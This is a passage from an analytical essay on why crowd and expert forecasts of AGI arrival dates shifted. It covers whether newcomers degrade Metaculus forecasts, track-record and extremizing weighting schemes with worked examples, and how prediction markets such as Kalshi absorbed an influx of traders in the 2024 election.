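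### People who were there all along

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) has the longest such record. The group wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Two of its members have reconstructed their median dates for AGI, Daniel Kokotajlo back to 2018 and Eli Lifland back to 2021.

| | Metaculus | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
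|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2047 (October) | 2029 (August) | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2036 (April) | 2029 (early in the year) | 2050 (July) |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 2027 | 2032 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The two men's forecasts give conflicting evidence about April 2022. Kokotajlo's date didn't move between August 2021 and early 2022, and only became 2027 in December 2022. Lifland's moved ten years earlier between 2021 and July 2022, because he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. There is no entry for him between those dates, so the April papers may not have influenced the change. Still, an individual who was paying attention could clearly have moved his date by six years in a few months.

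Over 2022 and 2023 as a whole, forecasts moved earlier in every group. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with excellent records, gave much earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022, according to 80,000 Hours. Published AI researchers' median date for machines that beat humans at every task also moved 13 years earlier between a 2022 survey and a 2023 one. The surveys didn't question the same people twice, but the organisers chose whom to invite by publication record, so a wave of excited newcomers couldn't simply join. Researchers who were keen on the subject may still have been more likely to reply.

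The comparison is clearest in 2025, when Metaculus's forecast moved later by about two and a quarter years, Lifland's by about two and a half and Kokotajlo's by about three and a half. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), published by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting tools, charts 14 other forecasters beside Metaculus. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved their forecasts later in 2025, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Newcomers to Metaculus can't have caused the changes in these individuals' forecasts.

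The direction then reversed, and everyone on the FutureSearch chart who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid 2028. Lifland's forecast moved earlier by a similar amount. By July, Wiblin had shortened his timeline by about a year, which he thought was fairly typical of the people he read. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier again.

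The big change in forecasts came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI itself was responsible for most of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%. Even his version of the group's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. This is a clear case of the same people changing their minds because of new evidence.

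Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a fixed panel, a named group whose membership stays the same between surveys. It compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid 2025 with those they gave in April and May 2026. Both times, they forecast how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

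Changes in who took part can't explain that rise, because the same people answered both times. The rise is small, though. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. An impact score also doesn't convert into a date, so the panel confirms the direction of the 2026 Metaculus move but not its size.

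The evidence from named people also has weaknesses. FutureSearch included only people who had published at least two dated forecasts, and people who haven't changed their minds have less reason to publish a second. The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo attributed his change in February 2025 mainly to an argument that Lifland was developing with a colleague, and Lifland thinks he moved in mid 2024 partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo and Lifland have also both forecast on Metaculus, so their agreement with the crowd is weaker evidence.

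Regular forecasters can also update late and all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, surveys reactions to the METR report in *Quickly, There's No Time* and argues that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since the companies had already described how fast they were moving. If he is right, regulars change their forecasts in the same week that newcomers join because both are responding to the same burst of attention. The number of forecasters then jumps along with the forecast, whether or not newcomers caused the shift.

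Even so, changes in who was forecasting can't fully explain the moves of 2025 and 2026, because people who had been forecasting for years shifted their dates in the same direction as Metaculus and by at least comparable amounts. Most of the movement in those two years probably came from forecasters updating their views. There is much less evidence for April 2022, when newcomers could account for anywhere from a little to nearly all of the six-year shift.

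Even when different groups' forecasts move in the same direction, it still matters who is forecasting. In 2022, 33 superforecasters answered a question that used Metaculus's definition of AGI and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. That spring, the Metaculus crowd gave it a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. If a few dozen of those superforecasters had joined the Metaculus question at once, the forecast date would have jumped later without any news. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, which would help to explain the gap. It also notes that the superforecasters knew less about the field and had already got the growth of training compute wrong.

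### What the crowd is forecasting

All these comparisons assume that people are answering the same question, and often they aren't. The Metaculus date is for a system that passes four tests, and many readers mean more than that by AGI. In April 2022 one commenter warned that the four tasks were already almost solved and that solving them wouldn't be enough to automate all human work. The person who had posted the news partly agreed, but thought that any such contest needs objective criteria and that a system meeting these would still have immense implications.

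Calling the question "almost solved" was premature, since it was still open in late 2026. 80,000 Hours thinks the definition is too strict because it requires general robotic skills, so an AI that could do most remote jobs might fail it. It also thinks the definition is too loose because it doesn't test whether a system can work independently for a long time or come up with new scientific ideas, so an AI that passed might be unable to do most of those jobs.

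Forecasts of "AGI" elsewhere are very different. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Their definition requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. That test is harder than Metaculus's in most respects, yet they expect it to be met sooner. Metaculus's robotics requirement may explain some of the difference, and the rest presumably comes from who is forecasting.

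Differences in how people read the question can also distort changes in the forecast over time. A newcomer who arrives from a headline about human-level AI may forecast that instead of what the criteria describe, and give a late date. One who arrives from a forum thread explaining how easily the criteria could be met will probably read them and give an earlier date, even if the two agree about what AI will be able to do and when. The April 2022 thread included that explanation, so some of the people who followed it to Metaculus may have been forecasting an easier event than the regulars were. Splitting the shift into its two effects wouldn't reveal this, because a regular who reread the criteria that week and moved from 2045 to 2035 would count towards the updating effect even though her opinion of AI hadn't changed.

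## Are newcomers worse forecasters, and does weighting by track record help?

Newcomers make a crowd's forecast worse if they are less accurate than the existing forecasters, or if they all err in the same direction. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of newcomers' and regulars' scores on Metaculus, so the evidence comes from comparing large crowds with small ones and from recalculating old forecasts with some of the participants left out.

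### Do bigger crowds forecast better?

Larger crowds forecast better, but only slightly. One online analysis scored Metaculus's Community Prediction on 626 resolved yes-or-no questions that lasted less than a year, a quarter of the way through each question's life. Crowds of 2 to 7 people had an average Brier score of 0.196, and crowds of 128 to 181 people averaged 0.150 (lower is better). Each doubling of the crowd improved the score by about 0.012, though the margin of error included no improvement.

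Most of the benefit came from the first few forecasters added. The analyst concluded that he would now trust a forecast from 10 people about as much as one from 30. This fits the formula for averaging, in which the term for personal errors shrinks quickly at first as people are added, while the shared error never shrinks.

A second analysis of 1,374 resolved questions found a correlation of −0.08 between the number of forecasters and the Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better, so bigger crowds did slightly better, but crowd size accounts for only about 0.6% of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation). On the 33 questions about AI, the correlation was +0.07, so bigger crowds did very slightly worse, but with so few questions, that is indistinguishable from no relationship.

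Neither analysis shows what would happen to a particular question if more people joined it, because popular questions differ from unpopular ones. Someone who reworked the first analysis found that popular questions looked easier almost entirely because more of them had near-certain answers. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the site's keenest users tend to forecast well and probably supply most of the forecasts on obscure questions. This would make small crowds look better than a random handful of people.

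Mass recruitment should be a cleaner test, but the contest announcements don't compare the newcomers' accuracy with the regulars'. Metaculus's 2025 contest with Bridgewater had 17,000 registrations, and its contest with the blog Astral Codex Ten drew over 3,000 forecasters, double the previous year's number. The Bridgewater contest ran again from January to March 2026 with $30,000 in prizes, and Bridgewater told entrants that they needed no experience. According to Metaculus, the first Bridgewater contest led to several job offers, so some of the entrants were very good, but little can be inferred about the typical entrant from the winners of a huge contest.

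Newcomers often don't stay long enough to build a record. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's tests of AI forecasters, gives head counts for the Metaculus Cup, a regular tournament open to anyone:

| Tournament | People taking part | Forecast on more than 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 |

Between fall and spring the crowd doubled, while the committed group grew by 12 people. Most of the extra participants answered only some of the questions, so there would have been little data for weighting them by track record.

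### The best forecasters against everyone else

The most informative study of Metaculus crowds tested whether a site would get more accurate forecasts by using only its best forecasters. Its author disclosed his work for Metaculus as a conflict of interest. He used 1,033 yes-or-no questions, each with at least 50 forecasters.

He ranked people by *reputation*, an internal Metaculus score that starts at −0.5 for everyone. Each time a question resolves, Metaculus compares each forecaster's points with those of the others, on a scale where the average is zero, and updates the forecaster's running average. A newcomer therefore starts just below average but above anybody with a clearly bad record, which gives bad forecasters a reason to open new accounts.

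For each question, he ranked the forecasters by their reputation before the question opened. He then recalculated the forecast for several groups, using Metaculus's usual recency-weighted median each time:

- the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 forecasters
- everyone except those best forecasters
- everyone except the 5 to 30 with the lowest reputations
- random groups as small as the best groups

The best forecasters never clearly outperformed the full crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they did worse on average. Five top forecasters also did worse than everyone else combined. A group of 30 did better than the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but on questions with more than 200, the rest always did better.

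Reputation did reflect forecasting skill, though. Random groups did much worse than equally sized groups of the best forecasters, and the full crowd always did better than the crowd without them. The best forecasters were more accurate individually, but there were too few of them to make up for losing everyone else's forecasts.

Removing the lowest-ranked forecasters made the forecast slightly worse, though the author had expected it to help or at least do no harm. One of his explanations is that the filter mostly removed new forecasters rather than bad ones, because newcomers start with low reputations. He also suggested that newcomers may be worse individually but still know things that the regulars don't.

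This is the best evidence that newcomers are useful, but it covers ordinary recruits, who join many different questions one or two at a time. It is much weaker evidence about 70 people who arrive in the same month after reading the same post. The study also removed at most 30 people, so it didn't test what happens when newcomers make up a large part of the crowd.

The design may also have favored large crowds because it scored forecasts over each question's whole life. Ten excellent forecasters' answers from March may all be out of date by September, while a crowd of 200 will almost always include someone who has just read the news. One reader suspected that this could explain the entire result. Reputation was also a rough measure, since it rewarded participation and usually penalized people who joined a question late, as newcomers drawn in by a news story often do.

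Other studies have found that selected forecasters do clearly better. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), elite crowds outperformed ordinary crowds three times their size, in both polls and markets. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested selection on data from a 2011–2015 tournament about world politics. They took the first 30 forecasts on each question and kept only the 20 or 10 from people with the best records in the previous season. This gave some of the clearest improvements of the methods they tried, although the median of all 30 forecasts was harder to improve on than the mean.

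These findings can be reconciled, because selection seems to help when it leaves enough people and those people keep their forecasts up to date. Karvetski and colleagues kept at least a third of the crowd and compared forecasts made within two weeks of each question opening, so none had time to go out of date. The Metaculus study often kept a twentieth of the crowd or less.

### How the weighting schemes work

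A site can also keep every forecaster but give some more influence. Metaculus did this for years with a second aggregate, the *Metaculus Prediction*. A proprietary model adjusted each person's forecasts for their past errors, weighted them by past performance, and pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. In the study of best forecasters, the Metaculus Prediction usually beat every other method, though its lead may have been smaller on questions with larger crowds.

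The Metaculus Prediction had only a small advantage over the simpler Community Prediction. On questions that resolved in 2021, their Brier scores were 0.107 and 0.108. Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and it now appears only in a tool for exploring past aggregates. Metaculus still gives each person a Peer score, which compares their accuracy with other forecasters' on the same question and averages zero across them, and a Baseline score, which compares them with chance. But the headline number uses neither score, so a newcomer and someone with ten years of excellent scores get the same weight if they forecast at the same time.

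The best-known weighting scheme came from the *Good Judgment Project*, one of five university teams in the tournament that supplied Karvetski and colleagues' data. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran it. The project did so well that the other four teams were out after two years, according to Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues, in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*. It combined forecasts in three steps:

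1. Reduce the weight of older forecasts.
2. Give more weight to people with better past accuracy, and to people who updated more often on the question at hand.
3. Push the weighted average away from 50%, which forecasters call *extremizing*.

A common formula for the last step turns a probability *p* into

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

where *a* is a number above 1. With *a* = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%, an average of 30% becomes 16%, and 50% stays where it is.

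A crowd forecast can sometimes be more confident than its members and still be reasonable. Suppose five people each know a different fact that points towards "yes", and each says 70%. Somebody who knew all five facts would be more confident than that, but the average is still 70%. If all five had read the same article, 70% would already be about right. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) argues that close collaborators' forecasts need little extremizing (pushing towards 0% or 100%), while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a superforecaster team in the Good Judgment Project often needed almost none.

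This is a weakness when a crowd grows suddenly. Twenty people who follow a link from one forum thread share much of their information, so a site that has tuned *a* on ordinary crowds will treat their agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) tested the project's three steps against prediction markets. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polled forecasts. But when the three steps were applied to forecasts from people working in teams, the polls were more accurate than the markets, by the widest margin at the start of long questions. This result doesn't show how much of the gain came from track records. Good Judgment also credits training and teamwork for its success, according to a summary in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*.

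*Contribution weights* measure how much each person improves or worsens a crowd's answer, which is slightly different from how accurate that person is. In *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen use this measure to keep the people who improve the answer and leave out those who worsen it. For each past question, their method scores the crowd's average with and without each person, and the difference is that person's contribution.

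In Metaculus's example, Alex, Bailey and Cedar forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. If the event happens, their average of 53% has a Brier score of 0.218.

| Left out | Average of the other two | Brier score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 40% | 0.360 | +0.142 |
| Bailey | 50% | 0.250 | +0.032 |
| Cedar | 70% | 0.090 | −0.128 |

After many questions, the method averages each person's contributions and drops anyone whose average is negative. The rest get equal weights or weights in proportion to their contributions. A forecaster contributes a lot by disagreeing with the crowd and being right, but very little by being accurate and always agreeing with it, because the crowd would have reached the same answer without them. This makes the method attractive for AI questions, where most forecasters have erred in the same direction. But newcomers have no past contributions, so anyone using the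 method has to leave them out or guess what they would contribute.

One way around this is to judge newcomers by their reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues used a language model to rate written explanations on 60 patterns, such as whether the forecaster uses past cases or oversimplifies the problem, and combined the ratings into one score. Across about 23,000 forecasts from three seasons, the score had an average correlation of about 0.16 with the accuracy of a single forecast, slightly higher than the 0.13 for the forecaster's record in the previous season. The score needs only one explanation, so it can be used from a forecaster's first day.

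However, the marks were more useful for identifying weak forecasts than for finding the best ones, and choosing forecasts by a single explanation did little to improve the crowd's answer. Choosing people by their explanations over a whole season worked better, but by then they had a track record. The explanations also date from before people could ask a chatbot to write a careful argument for any forecast.

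*Kairosis*, which did best in the test on 650 Metaculus questions, uses no track records. Hassoun and colleagues start by assuming a one-in-ten chance that the crowd's opinion changed between any forecast and the next. They sort the forecasts into five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). For each possible moment of change, they calculate how well the number of forecasts in each band fits two different crowds, one before and one after. This gives a probability for every possible date of the latest change. Each forecast's weight is the probability that it came after the latest change.

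### Five veterans and twenty newcomers

A small example shows how differently these schemes treat an influx. Five veterans each say 30%. Then 20 newcomers arrive and all say 70%.

| Rule | Aggregate |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62% |
| Plain median | 70% |
| Metaculus's recency-weighted median | 70% |
| Kairosis | 70% |
| Mean, each newcomer counting a tenth as much as a veteran | 41% |
| The same mean, extremized with *a* = 2 | 33% |
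| Median, each newcomer counting a tenth as much | 30% |
| Contribution weights, newcomers left out | 30% |

Kairosis assigns a probability of about 80% to a change immediately after the fifth forecast, and the newcomers end up with at least 95% of the weight, because the method doesn't distinguish a new crowd from new information. Hassoun and colleagues mention that the method could also take forecasters' skill into account, which would make it harder for people without track records to trigger a change.

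Extremizing makes the choice of weights matter more. Before extremizing, the plain mean is 62% and the mean weighted by track record is 41%, a gap of 21 points. Afterwards they are 73% and 33%, a gap of 40 points.

If a question has five veterans, giving newcomers a tenth of a veteran's weight protects the median until 50 newcomers arrive and match the veterans' total weight. In general, if a newcomer counts for a fraction *r* of a veteran, it takes 1/*r* newcomers to match each veteran. At a weight of one-tenth, matching 1,900 veterans would take 19,000 newcomers, more people than registered for the 2025 Bridgewater contest.

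That protection mostly disappears if the site also gives newer forecasts more weight. Under Metaculus's recency weights, the last 20 of 25 forecasts have about 42 times the weight of the first five. Cutting each newcomer's weight to a tenth still leaves the newcomers with 81% of the total, so the median stays at 70%. If the veterans reaffirm their forecasts after the newcomers arrive, the newcomers' share falls to about 10% and the median returns to 30%. Track-record weighting would work much better if the veterans kept returning, or if the site made recency matter less.

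### Why good weights are hard to find

Weighting by track record is harder than the table makes it look, because the tenth was an invented number. A real site has to estimate each person's weight from past results, and it often estimates badly. Researchers have found for decades that a simple average is surprisingly hard to beat, a result known as the *forecast combination puzzle*. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) explains part of the reason. The ideal weights depend on how large each person's errors are and how closely they match everybody else's, and a short history isn't enough to estimate all of those figures. There are 325 of them for 25 people and about 1.8 million for 1,900 people.

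Even comparing two forecasters takes many questions. Suppose a veteran and a newcomer answer the same questions, every event has a true probability of 70%, and the outcomes are independent. The veteran always says 70% and the newcomer always says 60%. The newcomer will have the better Brier score by luck about 35% of the time after ten questions, and still nearly 20% of the time after 64.

Long-standing forecasters have fairly stable skill. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between people's accuracy in one season and the next, higher than for any other measure they tested. But they multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions that person answered, so the correlation partly reflects how consistently people participate from season to season. They also included only people with at least five scored questions in the previous season, which excludes newcomers.

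Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, point out that measuring someone's skill with probabilities takes many more test questions than measuring their skill at estimating quantities. They tried to avoid this by weighting people on other signs of skill, such as the quality of their reasoning and their willingness to change their minds. Most of these methods beat a plain average or median, but most scored similarly to one another.

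A common shortcut is to assume that people's errors are independent and weight each person by 1 divided by their typical squared error. This works for ordinary newcomers but can fail badly in an influx. Suppose the question asks for a date, and a veteran's forecast is typically wrong by 10 years and a newcomer's by 30. Each newcomer then gets one-ninth of a veteran's weight. In the first case, the newcomers' errors are independent. In the second, the newcomers have all read the same article, which gives them a shared error of typically 20 years, and the rest of each newcomer's error is independent. Each newcomer is typically wrong by 30 years in both cases, so their track records would look the same. The table gives the typical error of the combined date.

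| Who counts | Newcomers' errors unrelated | Newcomers share an error |
|---|---|---|
| Five veterans only | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| All 25, equal weights | 5.4 years | 16.5 years |
| All 25, each newcomer at one-ninth | 3.7 years | 7.1 years |

When the errors are unrelated, the weighted crowd does better than the veterans alone, even though each newcomer is a third as accurate. This agrees with the Metaculus study, in which removing low-ranked forecasters made the forecasts slightly worse. When the newcomers share an error, the same weights make the forecast worse than if the site had ignored the newcomers. The best weight for each newcomer would then be about 1/85 of a veteran's. That weight can't be worked out from individual track records, because it depends on how similar the newcomers' errors are.

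Veterans also share errors. If their forecasts were all biased 15 years too late and the newcomers' weren't, a large influx of newcomers would improve the crowd forecast, and giving them less weight would preserve the error.

Most of the advanced methods that do model how people's errors are related also need a fixed group of forecasters, as *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) points out. Su and colleagues' method lets forecasters come and go. It starts with weights based on past performance, then reduces the weight of anyone whose current forecast is far from the center of the crowd. In their test on a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters, whose members come and go, it beat the standard methods.

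But the survey's members are professionals and don't arrive in waves. Suppose instead that a crowd has five veterans at 30% and 20 newcomers at 70%. Its center is the plain mean, 62%, which is 32 points from the veterans and 8 from the newcomers, so the veterans look like the outliers. If the method relies mainly on current forecasts, it gives each newcomer up to 16 times a veteran's weight. To avoid this, it needs to rely heavily on past performance, and someone must decide what past performance to assume for newcomers who have none.

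### Does a good record carry over to AI?

The Community Prediction has done noticeably worse on AI than on other subjects. One analysis in spring 2023 compared its scores on 64 resolved AI questions with its scores on all 1,735 resolved questions, averaged over the time each question was open:

| | AI questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.160 | 0.122 |
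| Always saying 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A Brier score of 0.210 is equivalent to giving about 54% to every event that happened and 46% to every event that didn't, which is barely better than always saying 50%. A score of 0.127 is equivalent to giving about 64% and 36%.

The Metaculus Prediction's lead over the Community Prediction was ten times as large on AI questions as on all questions, 0.050 against 0.005. This is the strongest evidence that a more sophisticated aggregate could help with AI forecasts. But it comes from only 64 questions, and many of them depended on the same few years of AI progress, so they amount to fewer than 64 independent tests. The Metaculus Prediction also extremized its forecasts and corrected people's habitual errors, so weighting by track record may explain only part of the gain.

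All of these questions had resolved, so most were short-term. A related analysis found 199 AI questions on Metaculus in March 2023, not counting grouped ones, and only 50 had resolved. On average, an AI question was due to resolve 30 years after it opened. Across all subjects on the site, only eight questions could be scored on forecasts made five years ahead. A good Metaculus track record therefore shows skill at predicting the next few months. Nobody has a long record of predicting technology decades ahead, and such records will come too late to help forecast the first general AI system.

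The evidence suggests that forecasting skill in other subjects may not carry over well to AI. Superforecasters earned their title mainly by forecasting geopolitics, and in Todd's comparison they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. Insiders' forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad were also more accurate than those of the best forecasters, so weighting by general track record would have made that forecast less accurate.

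In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of earlier studies, suggests that expertise may matter more in complex fields such as machine learning, and that it might be better to recruit machine-learning professionals who enjoy forecasting. It gives that suggestion only 40% confidence.

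A record built only on AI questions would be more relevant but much shorter. Someone who had answered all 64 of those resolved questions would have about as long a record as the veteran in the earlier example, who still lost to a worse forecaster nearly one time in five. Most people had answered far fewer.

The choice of which track records to weight by can move an AI forecast as much as an influx of newcomers does. In 2022, superforecasters expected general AI much later than the Metaculus crowd did, even under the same definition. Given the same set of answers, a site that weighted people by their geopolitical forecasting records would have published a much later date than one that weighted them by their knowledge of machine learning.

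The blog post *Elite-Only Financial Markets* raises a related objection to the advice in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that managers should pick a small elite based on past performance. The post accepts this advice for a manager who has well over a thousand forecasters, some 150 questions, about four years to test the forecasters and a trusted subordinate to do the choosing. It questions whether the advice suits public institutions, where people distrust one another's motives. An open crowd has the advantage that nobody has to approve its members, and a government that relied on a weighted forecast would have to defend the weights as well as the forecast.

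## What happens to a prediction market when new traders pour in?

A prediction market also gives its participants unequal weights, but these come from how much money each trader risks and how long they keep trading, so nobody has to choose or defend them.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose every trader buys contracts in proportion to the gap between their own probability, *q*, and the price, and sells if the price is above *q*. Write *λ* for the number of contracts they buy or sell per point of disagreement, which is larger for people with more money to risk. Buying and selling balance when the price is

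(*λ*₁*q*₁ + *λ*₂*q*₂ + …) / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)

In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) use the average of all traders' beliefs, weighted by money, as a benchmark for market prices. They warn that real prices can differ from this average when traders have different budgets and attitudes to risk.

Take the earlier crowd of 284, with an average belief of 30%, and let newcomers arrive who all believe 60%:

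- If 70 come and risk as much as the regulars do, the price rises to 36%.
- If 70 come and each risks a tenth as much, it rises to 31%.
- If one comes and risks as much as all 284 regulars together, it rises to 45%.

The formula describes a single moment, so it leaves out what happens next. Newcomers can't push the price any further once they have spent their money, and anyone who thinks they have pushed it too far can profit by trading against them.

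### Who corrects the price?

Robert Forsythe and colleagues proposed the *marginal-trader hypothesis* in 1992 to explain why prices were accurate in the 1988 election market on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. Only members of the University of Iowa could trade, and they hardly resembled the American electorate. As Crane and Strumpf summarise the hypothesis, the average participant had the usual biases, but a small group of active, unbiased traders set the price. If enthusiasts push a contract worth 50 cents up to 60, these traders sell until selling is no longer profitable.

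This suggests that newcomers do no harm, and a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle suggests that they can help. Informed traders make money only if somebody takes the other side of their trades, and nobody would if everyone were equally rational and well informed. People who trade for reasons other than information, whom economists call *noise traders*, make it worthwhile to be informed.

In the simplest version of Kyle's model, one trader knows what the contract is worth, others trade at random, and a dealer who sees only the combined orders sets the price. The informed trader hides among the random orders and trades just enough for the price to remove half of the dealer's uncertainty (measured as variance). If the amount of random trading doubles, the informed trader doubles their orders and earns twice as much, and the price is as accurate as before.

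So extra noise improves the price only if the larger profits attract more informed traders. With *N* of them who all know the same thing, the remaining uncertainty is 1/(*N* + 1) of the original, and each earns an amount proportional to

*σ* / (√*N* (*N* + 1))

where *σ* is the typical size of the random orders. Suppose one informed trader earns just enough to cover the cost of their research. Random trading must then grow about 2.1 times before a second can cover that cost too, and about 3.5 times before a third can. The remaining uncertainty falls from a half to a third, then to a quarter.

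Kyle's noise traders are as likely to buy as to sell, but newcomers who have all read the same headline tend to buy the same thing. Correcting the price then takes informed traders with enough money to bet against all the newcomers, and enough confidence to do it while the price is moving the other way.

There is good evidence that losing traders pay for the informed trading. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, and found that traders systematically overbet on "yes" in markets that mostly settle as "no". Their losses help cover what dealers lose to better-informed traders. According to Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026), about 3% of traders produce the market's accuracy and the majority fund it. More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026 US midterms,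 by one analysis reported in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

### Kalshi's first election

Kalshi began listing election contracts on 4 October 2024, a month before the presidential vote. Users bought $0.3 million worth on the first day and $114 million worth on election day. Of the month's $338 million, 63% came in the last five days. This is one of the largest influxes for which researchers have data on individual traders.

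Through that autumn, prediction markets put Donald Trump's chances 5 to 10 points above those of the leading poll-based models. Many critics blamed the traders. Better Markets' *Prediction Markets Fact Sheet* (2026) still blames them, arguing that risk-seeking young men dominate these markets and have no special ability to predict the future. Crane and Strumpf agree about who the traders were. On Kalshi, 86% were men and just over half were under 30.

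They tested whether this affected the price by grouping traders by trading frequency and looking up how people in each trader's home zip code voted.

| Trades placed | Share of users | Share of volume | Return per dollar traded | Share of presidential bets on Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.1% | −55.9% | 27% |
| 2–10 | 57% | 1.9% | −9.6% | 56% |
| 11–100 | 24% | 4.7% | −9.5% | 59% |
| 101–5,000 | 5% | 14.6% | −1.6% | 68% |
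| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% | 64% |

People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, perhaps because they wanted her to win or because a bet on the underdog paid more. Among people with ten trades or fewer, those living in areas that voted ten points more Republican put about five percentage points more of their money on Republican positions. Among people with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, the difference was 0.8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

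In Crane and Strumpf's model, an unrepresentative group of traders does not necessarily distort the price. The distortion is roughly proportional to how unrepresentative the traders are multiplied by how strongly their own type influences their forecasts, with both weighted by money. If either factor is zero, there is no distortion. By the same logic, a market full of AI enthusiasts would be biased only if they bet according to their enthusiasm.

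The 93% figure understates how much casual traders mattered. Volume counts selling as well as buying, so someone who trades the same $1,000 back and forth all day adds to it every time. People with 100 trades or fewer supplied about 45% of the dollars spent buying the two main presidential contracts. The finding about local politics still holds, because across all users combined, the share of money that went to Republican positions differed by only 0.6 points between money attributed to Republican voters and money attributed to Democratic voters.

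Four-fifths of the heavy traders' volume came from people who held substantial positions on both sides of a contract. They were trading on price movements more than betting on the winner. The heavy traders who mostly bet on one side still showed some link to local politics, with a gap of 4.8 points.

### Was the price better than the polls?

Crane and Strumpf compared Brier scores (lower is better) averaged over the last month of the campaign. A dash means there is no comparable score.

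| Forecaster | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (polls) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (polls) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist (polls) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

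The presidential column scores one event 30 times, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. A forecaster who gave Trump a 57% chance every day would have scored 0.185. If Harris had won, the order would have been reversed. The seven battleground states aren't independent tests either, because Trump won them all. The Senate races are a better test, and Kalshi beat FiveThirtyEight by only 0.004 on those.

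FiveThirtyEight did better than Kalshi in the House districts, where Kalshi had the better score in only four of 24. Those Kalshi contracts opened six days before the election and drew $236,000 in total, an average of less than $10,000 each. Crane and Strumpf say the sample is too small to tell whether thin trading or a bad week caused Kalshi's worse performance, but under their theory the cause would be a shortage of money.

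Unlike the uncapped markets, PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, which stops confident, well-funded traders from outweighing everyone else and makes the market more like a headcount. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%. Trump's contract traded at 22 cents the day before the election, which he won. PredictIt's 2024 forecasts fell between the polling models and the uncapped markets. The 2016 party comparison rests on only 239 people registered with a major party, but it fits the view that party loyalty shows up more when rules limit how much large traders can bet.

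### How far can we trust the result?

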